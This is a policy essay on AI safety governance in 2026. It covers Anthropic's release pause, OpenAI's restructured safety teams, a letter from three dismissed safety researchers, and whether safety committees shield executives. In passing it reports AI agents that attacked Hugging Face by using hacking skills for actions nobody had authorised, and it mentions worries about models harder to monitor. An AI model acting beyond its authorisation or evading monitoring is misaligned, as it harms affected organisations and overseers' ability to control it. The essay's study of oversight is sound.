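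Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, although Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and executives usually expect to suffer for holding back a product. One day's share price is poor evidence, particularly for a company that had been on the stock market for only eleven days. Its value had reached $2 trillion on the first day and then fallen to around $1.3 trillion. Still, investors evidently did not panic. Nolan adds that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, so the pause may also have helped Amodei win some of them back.

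Under one of the new rules, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future models. One member of Tarn's committee wanted a delay of that length and didn't get it. The rule would be worth copying elsewhere, because when the delay is fixed nobody has to ask for it and risk looking timid or obstructive, and a reviewer who finds a problem on the tenth day can still raise it in time. However, the rule applies only to Anthropic's own research, not to what it sells.

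### What happened to OpenAI's advisers

Whether people give unwelcome advice depends partly on what happened to others who gave it. OpenAI reorganised its safety staff several times between 2024 and 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team that studied the risks of highly capable AI, testified for Musk that the company dissolved the team in 2024. OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, and she left. In July 2026 OpenAI put safety under its vice-president of research and safety. Under the European code of practice, by contrast, a senior executive should monitor risks without also running the work that creates them.

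In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report, adding that senior staff on existing teams had taken over the work and that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Constantin published the denial and acknowledged that the outlet should have asked for comment first, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

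Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject, so they disagree mainly about whether that amounts to disbanding a team. A forum could find it easier to question one person responsible for biological risk than a whole team. But some dangers involve more than one subject. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used hacking skills to do something nobody had authorised, and somebody has to consider such risks together. Under the new arrangement that person is apparently Jain, who also explained publicly why GPT-6.1 Astra had not met the standard.

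ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists safety and policy staff who had recently left OpenAI, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam. The chief operating officer had also left and the chief revenue officer was leaving, so the departures don't show that OpenAI was pushing out safety staff in particular. But they left fewer people at the company who remembered why it had made its earlier decisions.

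### A letter from three dismissed researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the dismissals and the rumours about them had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

None of the three decided on releases, but they prepared the kind of evidence such decisions depend on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni had tested whether models were aligned, meaning that they did what people intended. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

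Most of the letter is a defence against accusations they had heard about:

- They say they were not the source of a leak to *The Information* about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and don't know who was.
- Korbak says he tried to follow the rules on sharing information with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation, when the company was still writing those rules.
- Balesni says he discussed joint safety commitments with other companies with the knowledge of his managers, top executives and some directors, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
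- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to end it, which it failed to do, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

They also mention a rumour about a confidential memo for the board, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

The letter gives only their side, and a company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential information. But even justified dismissals can affect colleagues. If the remaining researchers don't know what the three did wrong, they can't tell whether an ordinary conversation with an outside expert might get them fired, so the safest course is to say less. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, which it could do without conceding anything about the dismissals.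 Clear rules would also let the company discipline a real leaker without frightening everybody else.

Their other requests concern releases more directly. They want OpenAI to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to keep Altman's promise to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut its ties with METR, but in November it signed an agreement with METR and three other organisations.

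The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can do little for a dismissed colleague beyond giving advice. But the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the right to demand information, so it could obtain OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, compare them with the letter, and ask the remaining researchers whether they still report bad news.

### The launches nobody leaked

Journalists and litigants focus on releases that caused trouble, and companies like to publicise the occasions when they held back, so other decisions get less attention. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra dated 26 October. OpenAI also lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models. It had therefore cleared other GPT-6.1 models within weeks of withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

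Somebody made each of those decisions, presumably after taking advice. A system card describes a model's test results and safeguards, but it doesn't normally record that one reviewer wanted to wait. Unless something goes wrong, outsiders can't tell whether every member of the SAG read the evidence on GPT-6.1 Terra and found it reassuring, or whether they all assumed someone else had read it.

### Protection from blame, or a reason to refuse

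Critics of safety committees suspect that the committees mainly protect executives from blame. The best support for this comes from the disputes of 2022 and 2023. If Hagey's account is right, Altman twice claimed that others had approved something when they had not. He may have been mistaken rather than dishonest, but either way the claims would have discouraged further questions. They worked only until Toner found out what the committee had approved and the head lawyer gave his own version, after which they counted against Altman.

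The later cases offer less support for this suspicion. OpenAI's testers had been uneasy about the GPT-4o update, so the company could hardly blame them, and it admitted its mistake. In no known case has an executive defended a release that caused serious harm by pointing to a favourable recommendation. TSB's directors had many reassuring documents to point to, but AI developers have not yet had to defend themselves before a comparable regulator.

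More hopefully, committees may give an executive grounds to refuse a launch. A chief executive under pressure from customers and investors can cite a problem found by the safety staff without looking timid. OpenAI seems to have done this when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, since Jain's explanation gave it a technical reason for a decision that might otherwise have looked like weakness in front of its rivals. Amodei announced his pause without such help, perhaps because he had been arguing publicly for caution for months.

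There is also no clear evidence that advisers stopped a launch that the person in charge wanted in any of these cases. OpenAI's chief executive had already called for a slowdown when the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company set aside testers' doubts to launch the GPT-4o update. According to Murati, Altman avoided the safety board altogether with GPT-4 Turbo.

Three cases are far too few to conclude that executives never delay a release over a colleague's concerns. If an executive had quietly postponed a launch by two weeks for that reason, neither of them would have had much reason to tell a journalist.
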